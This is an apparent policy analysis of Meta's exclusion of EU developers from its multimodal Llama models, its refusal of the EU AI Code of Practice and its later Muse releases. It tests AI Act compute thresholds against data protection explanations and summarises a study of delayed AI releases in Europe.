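In August, Meta's chief executive and the head of Spotify made a broader complaint in *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (Zuckerberg and Ek, 2024). Their main example of bad European regulation was the uneven application of the GDPR. They complained that regulators had told Meta to delay training because the regulators could not agree on how to proceed, without finding that Meta had broken any law. A few lines later, they wrote that Meta could not release its image model in Europe because of "the current regulatory uncertainty".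 But they also attacked "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms", a phrase that fits the AI Act much better than the GDPR.

On 19 September Meta and other companies published an open letter as an advertisement in the Financial Times. According to *Meta, Ericsson, and many others sign open letter to EU* (Bicheno, 2024), 59 companies endorsed it, including Ericsson, SAP and Spotify. Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024) gives the full text. The signatories said that Europe risked missing out on open models and multimodal models. They blamed data protection authorities for "huge uncertainty" about which data companies could use for training, and asked for quick and consistent decisions under EU data rules.

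The signatories did not mention the AI Act, although Capacity Media's *Meta, Ericsson, SAP warn EU AI Act may hinder innovation and competitiveness* presented the letter as a protest against it. Analysts interviewed for GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* were more cautious. Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute found the letter confusingly vague and noted that Meta was the only big name in AI to sign it. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group thought the problem was that the GDPR takes no clear position on web scraping, so national authorities had reached slightly different conclusions.

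Six days after the letter, Meta released Llama 3.2. The series included two text-only models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and two that also accepted images, with 11 billion and 90 billion. Only the image models were closed to EU developers.

Llama 4 followed on 5 April 2025 with two models, Scout and Maverick, both closed to EU developers on the same terms. Meta had built image understanding into the Llama 4 models from the start, so it had no separate text model to offer. EU developers were therefore excluded from Llama 4 altogether, rather than only from the image features as with Llama 3.2.

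### Who the licence excluded

The Llama 3.2 licence grants worldwide rights to use, copy, modify and distribute the models, but the use policy that forms part of it makes an exception for the EU. The policy text in Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* withholds those rights for multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeats the clause with only the model's name changed.

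The exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. It withholds rights, such as copying and modifying a model, that a developer needs but someone using a photo app does not. The exception also had commercial value for Meta, which told Axios it wanted to put multimodal models into its smart glasses and other products.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the restriction works for companies:

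| Who wants to use the model | May they? |
|---|---|
| A company based in the EU | No |
| A person living in the EU, for their own projects | No |
| A person living in the EU, as an employee of a non-EU company | Yes, for that work |
| The EU office of a company based elsewhere | Yes |
| A non-EU subsidiary of an EU company | Yes, but its EU affiliates may not take part in development or distribution |
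| A non-EU company selling a product in the EU | Yes |
| A European customer using that product | Yes |

A start-up in Lyon therefore could not build a document reader on Llama 3.2's image models, while a competitor in Chicago could build one and sell it in Lyon. This restriction was milder than the original announcement suggested. Axios had reported in July that the decision might also stop non-EU companies from offering products in Europe that used the models.

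Meta backed the licence with a technical barrier. When Llama 3.2 came out, EU visitors who tried to download the image models from Hugging Face saw a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU, according to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. They could still download the text-only models. The block depended on where the visitor was, while the licence depended on where the person or company was based, so an engineer in Paris working for an American firm could have the right to use the model but be unable to download it there.

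These terms were poorly suited to avoiding the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines later required developers who want to avoid a provider's duties to exclude distribution and use in the EU. Meta's clause allowed both, as long as the companies building on the model were based elsewhere. The guidelines did not exist when Meta drafted the clause, but a company whose main aim was to keep a model off the European market would probably have restricted products sold there too.

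The licence's EU exclusion does not match where the GDPR applies either. Meta groups customers in the EEA and Switzerland together, under a contract with its Irish subsidiary, but excludes only the EU from the image models. A developer in Oslo could use them, although the GDPR applies in Norway. The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024) reported that noyb had complained to the Norwegian regulator. The AI Act, by contrast, does not apply in Norway until the EEA countries adopt it. Meta's lawyers may simply have used "EU" as shorthand, but the exclusion slightly favours an explanation that involves EU law beyond data protection.

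### Testing the compute explanation

Meta released its largest models in the EU and withheld smaller ones, the opposite of what the AI Act's compute threshold would have led it to do.

Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model that Meta released in July 2024, was available in the EU even though its training compute was nearly four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for presuming systemic risk. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The usual formula, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.79 × 10^25.

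The training compute of the Llama 3.2 image models is harder to estimate because Meta did not train them from scratch. It took a finished text model and attached an adapter, a set of extra layers that feed information from an image encoder into the language model. The underlying text model can be identified from benchmark scores. Meta's *llama-3.2-90b-vision-instruct* (2024) lists results on four text benchmarks, and they exactly match those of Llama 3.1 70B. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, for example, both models score 46.7.

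The compute for the 90-billion-parameter model therefore has two parts. If Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter text model on its full corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta reports that the image training took about 1.78 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At half the chips' peak speed, the rate in the Commission's worked example, that is about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the total to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

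That estimate is too close to the threshold to rule out that the model exceeded it, since the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. But the assumption that the chips ran at half of peak speed is probably too high. Meta's figures for Llama 4 imply about a quarter of peak, which would lower the total for the 90-billion-parameter model to 7.8 × 10^24. The same method puts the 11-billion-parameter image model at about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly an eighth of the threshold. Meta excluded EU developers from both models.

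Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models, each with 17 billion active parameters. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, so the formula puts their training compute at 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, also counts only active parameters when it estimates the compute of other developers' models.

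Using total parameters would put both models far above the threshold, at 2.6 × 10^25 for Scout and 5.3 × 10^25 for Maverick, but Meta's hardware figures rule this out. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reports 7.38 million H100 hours for pre-training. Even at the peak speed implied by the Commission's example, those hours would allow only about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the two models together. At half of peak, they allow 1.3 × 10^25. Dividing that total in proportion to the formula's estimates gives 8.4 × 10^24 for Scout and 4.6 × 10^24 for Maverick, both below the threshold.

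| Model | Input | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^25 threshold | Licensed to EU developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Text | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2% | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Text and images | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | No |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Text and images | 7.8–9.4 × 10^24 | 78–94% | No |
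| Llama 4 Scout | Text and images | 4.1 × 10^24 | 41% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Text and images | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | No |

One complication is Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used as a teacher for Scout and Maverick, which learned partly by imitating its output. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* reports that Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, and Lockwood's *Llama 4* reports that it was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. Those figures imply at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, more than five times the threshold. Lockwood writes that Meta abandoned Behemoth before releasing it because it performed poorly.

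Only in July 2025 did the Commission issue guidance that a teacher model's compute does not count towards its student's total, so in April a cautious lawyer might have worried that Behemoth's compute would count towards the totals for Scout and Maverick. But this is unlikely to be why Meta excluded the EU. Meta had also used Llama 3.1 405B to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models after their main training, and it offered those models in the EU without an exclusion clause.

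### The calendar and the difference between text and images

The dates also weaken the AI Act explanation. Meta released Llama 3.2 ten months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and Llama 4 nearly four months before. A company worried mainly about these duties had a reason to release models in Europe early, because any model released there before August 2025 had two extra years to comply.

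A company anticipating the systemic-risk duties might have held back a model in 2024, but that does not explain why Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, trained with almost four times the threshold compute, and held back a model trained with an eighth of it.

The AI Act's general duties do not explain the choice either, because they apply to text and image models alike. The one difference is that the Commission may consider a model's input and output types when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, which could have made an image model slightly riskier to release. But the image models faced only the possibility of designation, while Llama 3.1 405B was above the threshold and therefore already presumed to pose a systemic risk.

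Safety concerns do not explain the decision any better. Meta tested whether the image features of Llama 3.2 would give people more scientific help with chemical or biological weapons than Llama 3.1 did, and judged this unlikely. Developers in the EU already had the text model inside the 90-billion-parameter version, so Meta withheld only the ability to process images.

Images raise harder questions than text under data protection law. Meta trained Llama 3.2's image models on 6 billion pairs of images and text, and said it had tested them for the risk of identifying individuals and taken measures to reduce it. When the models came out, European regulators had not yet settled how data protection law applied to deploying a model trained on personal data. The Irish regulator had asked the European Data Protection Board for its opinion that month.

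The data protection explanation also has gaps. The training data for Llama 3.2's image models ended in December 2023, months before Meta told Europeans that it would start using their posts, so the pause of June 2024 did not remove European posts from these models. A shortage of European data also does not explain a ban on European developers. It might make a model worse at European languages, and Meta supported only English for questions about images, but developers could have fixed some of that by fine-tuning. The exclusion makes more sense as a response to the legal risk that a regulator would later decide Meta had trained on photographs unlawfully, though Meta did not publicly describe such a risk for these models.

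Llama 4 fits the data protection explanation somewhat better. Meta trained it partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with Meta AI. Meta released the model about seven weeks before it started training on Europeans' public content, so it had presumably left their accounts out. But people outside Europe also post photographs of Europeans, and an objection form would not remove all of those.

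Meta planned to release the image models in the UK, so the text of data protection law cannot fully explain why it withheld them from the EU. Slower regulators in the EU could explain the difference, as Meta's representative suggested, but so could fear of the AI Act, which does not apply in the UK.

### The remaining arguments for the AI Act

The main evidence linking the AI Act to the exclusions is press coverage of Llama 4. The Decoder reported that, according to Meta, the clause was due to "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the Act. The quoted phrase is general and resembles what Meta had been saying about data protection since the previous summer. The Decoder also described the restriction as new, but Meta had used the same wording for Llama 3.2 about six months earlier, so its use for Llama 4 does not need a new explanation. Even so, Meta's reasons may have changed by April 2025,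 when the AI Act's duties were months away and the Code of Practice was still in draft.

Meta's statements are also consistent with the AI Act having played a part. "Unpredictable" regulation could include any European law, and Zuckerberg and Ek clearly disliked rules aimed at hypothetical harms. Meta could name the GDPR as its example and still count the Act among the reasons Europe is a difficult market. The compute figures rule out, with reasonable confidence, the narrower claim that Meta withheld these models because they crossed the threshold.

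The Act may also have influenced how Meta describes Llama. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, examined a theory that Meta calls Llama "open source" partly because the Act relaxes some duties for free and open-source models without requiring a recognised open-source licence. He found the theory credible but stressed that he is not a lawyer. In an update to his post, he noted that Meta was already stretching the term in 2017, long before the Act.

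The theory is more about the words Meta uses than about which models it releases. The exemption treats text and image models alike, so a company hoping to use it had no reason to withhold only its image-capable models. Llama's licence would also fail the Commission's later test of a free licence, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

Meta may also have used the exclusion to put pressure on regulators. Its statements in the summer of 2024 all asked European authorities for changes, and withholding a product makes such requests more concrete. Meta lost no direct sales by denying free weights to European developers, and the exception for end users let non-EU companies keep selling products in Europe. GZERO Media called the September letter "a pressure campaign with few specifics". Meta could have had this motive and a real legal worry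 at the same time, and there is no direct evidence of how much the motive mattered.

If the dispute over posts had been the only obstacle, Meta might have lifted the restriction once it could train on Europeans' public content. But its FAQ page still set out the EU restriction in 2026, when the site also listed its newer Muse models. Meta may have left the old licence alone because developers had moved on to better models. The AI Act may have given it another reason. If Llama 4 was not on the EU market before August 2025, the Act's duties would apply as soon as Meta opened it to European developers, whereas an earlier release there would have given Meta two extra years to comply.

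## Meta's refusal of the EU code and its releases since

In July 2025, three months after withholding Llama 4 from European developers, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The refusal affected only how Meta would show that it complies with the AI Act, whereas the Llama 4 licence restricted who could use the model. Meta later placed new models on the EU market, and by October 2026 it had published two new open-weight models.

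### What the Code's three chapters ask

The transparency chapter commits signatories to describe each model on a standard form, keep the form up to date, and share the relevant parts with the AI Office and with companies that build on the model. Like the Act, the chapter exempts developers who release a model under a free licence, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The copyright chapter applies to every general-purpose model, open or closed. Signatories promise that their web crawlers will respect robots.txt, a file that websites use to turn crawlers away, and will not get around paywalls. They also promise to reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works and to name a contact for complaints.

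The safety and security chapter is the only one limited to systemic-risk models, so whether it applies depends on the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Signatories must write a framework for managing risk and test each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. They must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, bring in independent evaluators in many cases, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model reaches the market.

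Two provisions in this chapter make it easier to publish weights. The commitment to protect weights against theft ends once the developer publishes them, and it does not cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. The Code has no similar exemption for misuse, so a developer that plans to publish weights has to judge the remaining risk acceptable without counting on account bans or filters on its own servers.

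### What a signature changes in law

The Act imposes the same duties on signatories and non-signatories. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence of compliance until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A non-signatory has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest comparing those methods with the measures in the Code and explaining the gaps.

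Refusing therefore means some extra work and some loss of privacy for a company. Under the guidelines, companies that don't sign the Code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they operate. Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, also describes more legal certainty for signatories and more inspections for everyone else. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

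The Commission also offered signatories some leniency for the first year, when the AI Office would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The benefit was limited, because the Commission could not fine anyone until that year was over.

### Kaplan's reasons, and who signed

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He said Meta shared the concerns of European companies that had asked for more time, and that the overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

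Kaplan did not say which measures went too far. The copyright chapter is a plausible candidate, since the Act requires a copyright policy but does not specify how crawlers should behave or how companies should handle complaints. The provisions on independent evaluators are another, because the Act requires testing but does not require outsiders to do it. He did not mention open weights or the compute threshold, and his only reference to large models was the phrase "frontier AI models", which also covers closed models.

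The Commission reduced some of the uncertainty the same day by publishing guidelines on how to count training compute and which licences count as free. Meta did not change its mind, and a year later, in July 2026, it was still telling the EU that it had not signed the code.

Most of Meta's large Western competitors signed the Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the main European developer of open-weight models. No large Chinese laboratory was on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the Code as harmful to innovation.

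The list of signatories fits poorly with the view that Meta refused the code in protest against compute-triggered duties. Mistral and IBM signed, though both publish weights. xAI accepted only one of the code's three chapters, the one that depends on compute. Meta may have objected to all three, but Kaplan did not single out the chapter that begins at 10^25 FLOP in his statement.

### A refusal that kept no model out

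Meta had excluded EU developers from Llama 4 before the Code existed, so its refusal could not have caused that exclusion. The models Meta released after the refusal are a better test, and all of them came too late for the Act's grace period for older models.

The first was Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026 as a closed model. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, people could use it free through Meta's website and app, and selected partners got early developer access. Meta kept the parameter count, architecture and training methods secret. The article called the change a significant loss for the many developers who had built projects on Llama.

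The model was on the EU market from the start. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the Act requires for every general-purpose model, names the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider and gives the EU market date as 4/8/26. This means 8 April, not 4 August, because the research group AIAL had already assessed the document on 21 July. Meta filed a similar summary for Muse Image, a separate model, with an EU market date of 7 July.

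These releases also bear on the older dispute over Llama. In 2024 and early 2025, while Meta was arguing with the Irish regulator about training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, it withheld its image-capable models from EU developers. By April 2026, Meta had found a way to train on the posts, and the AI Act's duties were binding. Muse Spark, which takes images and speech as well as text, still reached the EU on its release date. Meta had trained it on those posts and other sources, with material in EU languages. If the Act had been the main obstacle, EU access should have worsened once its duties applied. The comparison is imperfect because Meta runs Muse Spark on its own servers and did not give Europeans the weights.

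Meta's refusal is recorded in the summary it published on the EU's template, where it answered "No" to whether it had signed the Code. Asked how it respects publishers who opt out of data mining, Meta referred readers to its web page about crawlers. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, with the lowest marks for the section on synthetic data, where Meta did not name the AI models it had used to generate training material. Still, Meta had published a summary when many developers had not, so it does not fit Mondaq's description of the firms that received the AI Office's copyright letters in August 2026.

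### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Wonder

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a dense model with 29.6 billion parameters that reads text and images and that Meta distilled from Muse Spark. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence with no regional limits, and NVIDIA lists its deployment area as global. European developers can therefore download an image-reading Meta model, which the licences for Llama 3.2's image models and Llama 4 had barred them from doing.

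Glimmer is the kind of model the Act's open-source exemption was written for. Its Apache 2.0 licence meets the Commission's criteria for a free licence, and the model is probably well below the compute threshold. By the usual formula, a dense model of its size would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the compute Meta used for its teacher does not count. The safety case for publishing it was also fairly easy to make. NVIDIA's page lists six tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model, on all of them. On a virology test, Glimmer scored 37% and Kimi K3 scored 48%.

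On the day of Glimmer's release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to open a version of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* described version 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model at the time. The Commission had gained its power to fine developers eight days earlier. Meta would have been unlikely to make this promise then if fear of the AI Act were leading it to hold back weights.

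When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any Chinese model. *Muse Spark*, a guide by the software vendor Mixpeek that covers events up to 15 October, still listed the model as available only through Meta's API and a reseller.

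On 12 October Meta launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. In an interview that day Wang called Muse Wonder and its larger variant "true frontier models" (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, as it had promised in August. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for any one token, and accepts text, images, audio and video. Arab 48, citing SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta built it on version 1.2 and gave it extra safety training for use outside the company's own controls.

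| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights | Evidence on availability in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed | Meta gives the same day as its EU market date |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open, Apache 2.0 | The licence has no regional limit |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed, with no decision announced at launch | No separate evidence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed | No clear evidence either way |
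| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open, Muse Model License | Meta's announcement sets no regional limit |

Meta released the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after the closed service became available on 5 August. The AI Act might have contributed to the delay by requiring tests and a risk assessment, but Meta also had other work to do, including safety training and a version for Apple's desktop computers. By the time it released the open version, Meta was selling two stronger models. Nothing suggests that the open version reached Europe later than anywhere else.

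### Whether Europeans may use Muse Spark Open

Meta released the weights under a new licence, the Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, and mentions no restriction by country. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, the main condition applies to businesses that, together with their affiliates, have had more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past twelve months. They must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model or its output through a programming interface. The article also says developers may fine-tune the model and distil smaller ones from it, and does not mention an EU exclusion.

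The evidence therefore suggests that the licence lacks the clause that kept Europeans from using Llama 4. This is not proven, because Meta put the Llama exclusion in a use policy, and an announcement or news summary might not mention such a clause. Mixpeek also describes the Hugging Face download as gated, meaning users must request access or accept terms first. Meta used a barrier on the same platform to turn away European visitors in 2024 and could do so again, although no sign of a regional block has emerged.

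Another clue is that the companies hosting the model include Nebius, which TechCentral.ie describes as a Dutch company in which Meta has invested heavily. The Llama 4 terms would have excluded such a company. Nebius's role shows that Meta is willing to supply the model through an EU company. It doesn't show what rights the standard licence gives EU developers, because Nebius probably needs a separate agreement with Meta anyway under the revenue condition.

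Under the AI Act, the Commission does not count a licence as free if some commercial users need a separate one, so Muse Spark Open fails this test because of its revenue condition, while Glimmer passes. Meta must therefore document Muse Spark Open for the authorities and for companies that build on it, however little compute it used. Meta could have chosen Apache 2.0 for both models, but it evidently cared more about stopping large cloud companies from selling Muse Spark Open than about avoiding some documentation.

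### Whether Muse Spark Open crosses the threshold

Meta has not published the model's training compute, but its disclosures allow a rough estimate. The training summary for Muse Spark reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 10 trillion of images and video, and more than 10 trillion of audio. If Muse Spark Open has the same number of active parameters as the original and Meta used all of the data once, the formula gives at least

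6 × (42 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is three-quarters of the threshold before counting reinforcement learning. If later training took 20% of the total, the share cited earlier for DeepSeek's R1, the figure would be about 9.5 × 10^24. Meta gave only lower bounds for the amount of training data, and with about 40 trillion tokens the main training run alone would exceed 10^25.

The estimate could be wrong because the summary describes an earlier version of the model, Meta never confirmed that the versions share an architecture, and Meta may not have trained on every token it collected. Muse Spark Open is still probably close to the threshold or above it.

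*Life After Llama* reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark matched the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. This claim must be about how efficiently Meta can now reach Maverick's level, not about the total compute of the finished model. Maverick took roughly 2 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A tenth of that is enough to train a model with 42 billion active parameters on fewer than two trillion tokens, far less data than Meta reported to the EU.

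If the estimate is roughly right, Muse Spark Open is one of the clearest tests of the deterrence argument. Meta could be fined up to about $5 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, and because it didn't sign the Code, it has to defend its own methods of compliance. It still published the weights of a model at or near the threshold, apparently without excluding the EU.

Meta did some of the work set out in the Code's safety chapter. It said it had evaluated the model under its own framework for the most severe risks and that the model met the framework's conditions for release. It planned to publish the full evaluation report after the weights were available. Under the Code, the AI Office should have the developer's report by the time of release, though a developer may send the office material without publishing it.

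### Why Meta keeps its best models closed

Zuckerberg signalled the change on 30 July 2025, twelve days after Kaplan's post and three days before the AI Act's duties began. In a letter about superintelligence that Fortune (2025) quoted, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He attributed the caution to the risks of more powerful AI rather than to European law, despite the timing.

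Wang gave a similar explanation when Meta released Muse Spark Open. According to TechCentral.ie, which cites Bloomberg, he said that for security and performance reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, but that it wants to keep offering good open alternatives. It is not entirely clear what he meant by "performance". He may have meant that the most capable models carry more risk, or that Meta would lose an advantage by giving them away.

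Meta's commercial motive for withholding the weights is clearer from the products it sells. The company planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. CNA's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that Muse Wonder would power a personal assistant, at first for subscribers, and that the larger variant was available to subscribers of Meta's coding tool. The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model* adds that outside developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's paid API. If Meta published the weights, competitors could sell the same model for less.

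Business Standard attributes Meta's original move away from open models to the poor reception of Llama 4. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives an analyst's view that Meta closed its models to chase Anthropic and OpenAI, then reopened some when customers began to worry about the cost of running AI and to want more control. Neither explanation involves the AI Act, and both fit the order of events better than a legal explanation does, because the Act's compute threshold stayed the same while Meta closed its models and then reopened some.

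The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk class, and Constantin and TechCentral.ie point to this as another possible influence on Meta. Constantin notes that the exemption stops about where frontier models begin, and TechCentral.ie writes that Meta's strategy "aligns with" the Act's legal framework. Neither quotes anyone at Meta who gave this as a reason. The strategy does fit the Act in one respect, since the small model that Meta released under a free licence can claim the exemption and Muse Wonder almost certainly could not.

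But the exemption does very little for Meta. Meta names its Irish subsidiary as the provider, so it does not need the relief from appointing an EU representative, and the rest concerns technical documentation. Losing that relief makes openness slightly less attractive, but keeping Muse Wonder closed saves Meta no paperwork, because the same documents are due whether or not it publishes the weights. This paperwork seems unlikely to have outweighed the revenue from subscriptions, especially since Meta gave up the exemption for Muse Spark Open by choosing a restrictive licence.

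A better argument for the Act's influence is that its duty to mitigate risk is harder to meet with open weights. This duty would be more demanding for Muse Wonder than for a weaker model, and Meta's lawyers may have raised it. But Meta did not publish Muse Wonder's weights anywhere, although it could have excluded the EU and published them elsewhere, as it had done with Llama 4. A European rule is a much better explanation for excluding Europe than for keeping a model closed in the United States.

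Meta's choice of which models to open also seems to depend more on competition than on compute. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model when Zuckerberg promised to release its weights, but it belonged to Meta's third-best generation by the time he did. On one programming benchmark, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Kimi K3 scored 85, according to Meta's figures as reported by Arab 48. Meta loses little by giving away a model that is worse at coding than a free Chinese competitor, and doing so may attract developers who would otherwise use the Chinese model. Wang told interviewers that he wanted the centre of open-source AI to remain in the United States.

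### Zuckerberg's complaint about American rules

In a 14-page essay published alongside Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Zuckerberg directed his complaints about regulation at Washington. He wrote that foreign laboratories have an advantage in open models because "American labs have to comply with many additional restrictions on training data". He asked for a change of policy on data and distillation, and said that restricting foreign open models would not be an effective solution. He also complained that it is harder to build data centres in the United States than in China.

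None of these obstacles depends on how much compute a developer uses. Rules on training data apply to both small and large models, and to closed developers too, although closed developers can charge customers to cover their costs. Business Standard reports that the Trump administration had told companies earlier that month that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, so federal safety policy added little to the burden.

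The essay also committed Meta to giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them, according to Axios. Zuckerberg nevertheless rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few companies should control it. This is in tension with his decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. TechCentral.ie notes the same tension in a podcast interview, in which he suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

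His choice of target is modest evidence about the AI Act. He was writing for an American audience during an American argument over Chinese models, and had little to gain there by attacking the EU. He had been willing to blame European regulation two years earlier, when he named it as a reason for withholding a model, but in August 2026 he was promising to release one.

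## How often AI models reached Europe late or not at all

Meta is only one company, and its dispute with European regulators was unusually long. To find out how common late or missing releases were, GovAI compared 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom between June 2018 and May 2026. Most reached Europe on time. GovAI usually attributed the exceptions to regulation, mainly data protection law.

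### How the study counted

The researchers used the United States as their baseline, counting a release as a case if the EU or the UK got it later or never. For each case they searched public sources for the most likely reason and named a primary cause, while accepting that other causes might have contributed. The rates combine delays with permanent exclusions, so a model that arrived ten weeks late counts as much as one that never arrived.

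A delay can also affect only one way of using a model. In the spring of 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became available on the web in Europe 71 days after it did in the US, but developers in the EU could use it through Anthropic's programming interface (API) from the first day.

Counting models also leaves out many products built on them. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, written in the week Meta released Llama 4, reported that Google's AI summaries of search results had reached only eight EU countries, nine months after the United States. Meta's chatbots inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram had taken 18 months to reach Europe. European consumers may therefore have waited for AI features more often than the rates for models suggest.

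### The results

| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the model then ranked best | 71 days, on the web only | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The ranking in the third row is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3 Opus was the only top-ranked model that reached the EU late.

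Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, which raises the average. If it made a fifth of the 375 releases, or 75, it would account for about 20 of the roughly 41 EU cases, and the combined rate for the other three companies would be about 7%.

GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases, which appears to be the sum for the two markets, since 11% of the 375 models is about 41 and 7% is about 26, or 67 before allowing for rounding. The 68 would represent 18% of the dataset only if no model was affected in both markets, which is unlikely because the two share most of their data protection law. A model affected in both was probably counted twice, so the number of separate models is between about 41 and 68.

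The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that was not ready. In the remaining three, public sources probably did not make the main cause clear. Regulation's share is 82% to 87%, depending on how those three are counted.

Delays became rarer over time. GovAI offers two explanations. The companies turned from research groups into businesses, with compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere, and regulators made it clearer how data protection law applies to language models.

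### Why data protection law comes out as the main barrier

The researchers found that data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained on personal data. They also found that image, audio and live video models faced more obstacles than text models. A compute threshold would not produce this pattern.

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the GDPR accounted for most of the 56 regulatory delays, so up to 27 could have had another regulatory cause. Since GovAI found no strong evidence that any other law caused delays, some of these may be cases in which a company complained about European regulation without naming a law.

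Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish Data Protection Commission raised concerns, and the regulator confirmed the delay. According to the law firm Akin Gump, Google then gave users more information about how it used their data, let them opt out of some uses, and let them choose whether it saved or deleted their conversations. It also agreed to send the regulator a report after Bard had been running in the EU for three months.

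Google could make those changes because it ran Bard on its own servers. A developer that publishes weights never receives the conversations people have with their downloaded copies, so it can't offer such controls and has less need of them. Its data protection problem is with the training data, and it has to resolve that problem before release.

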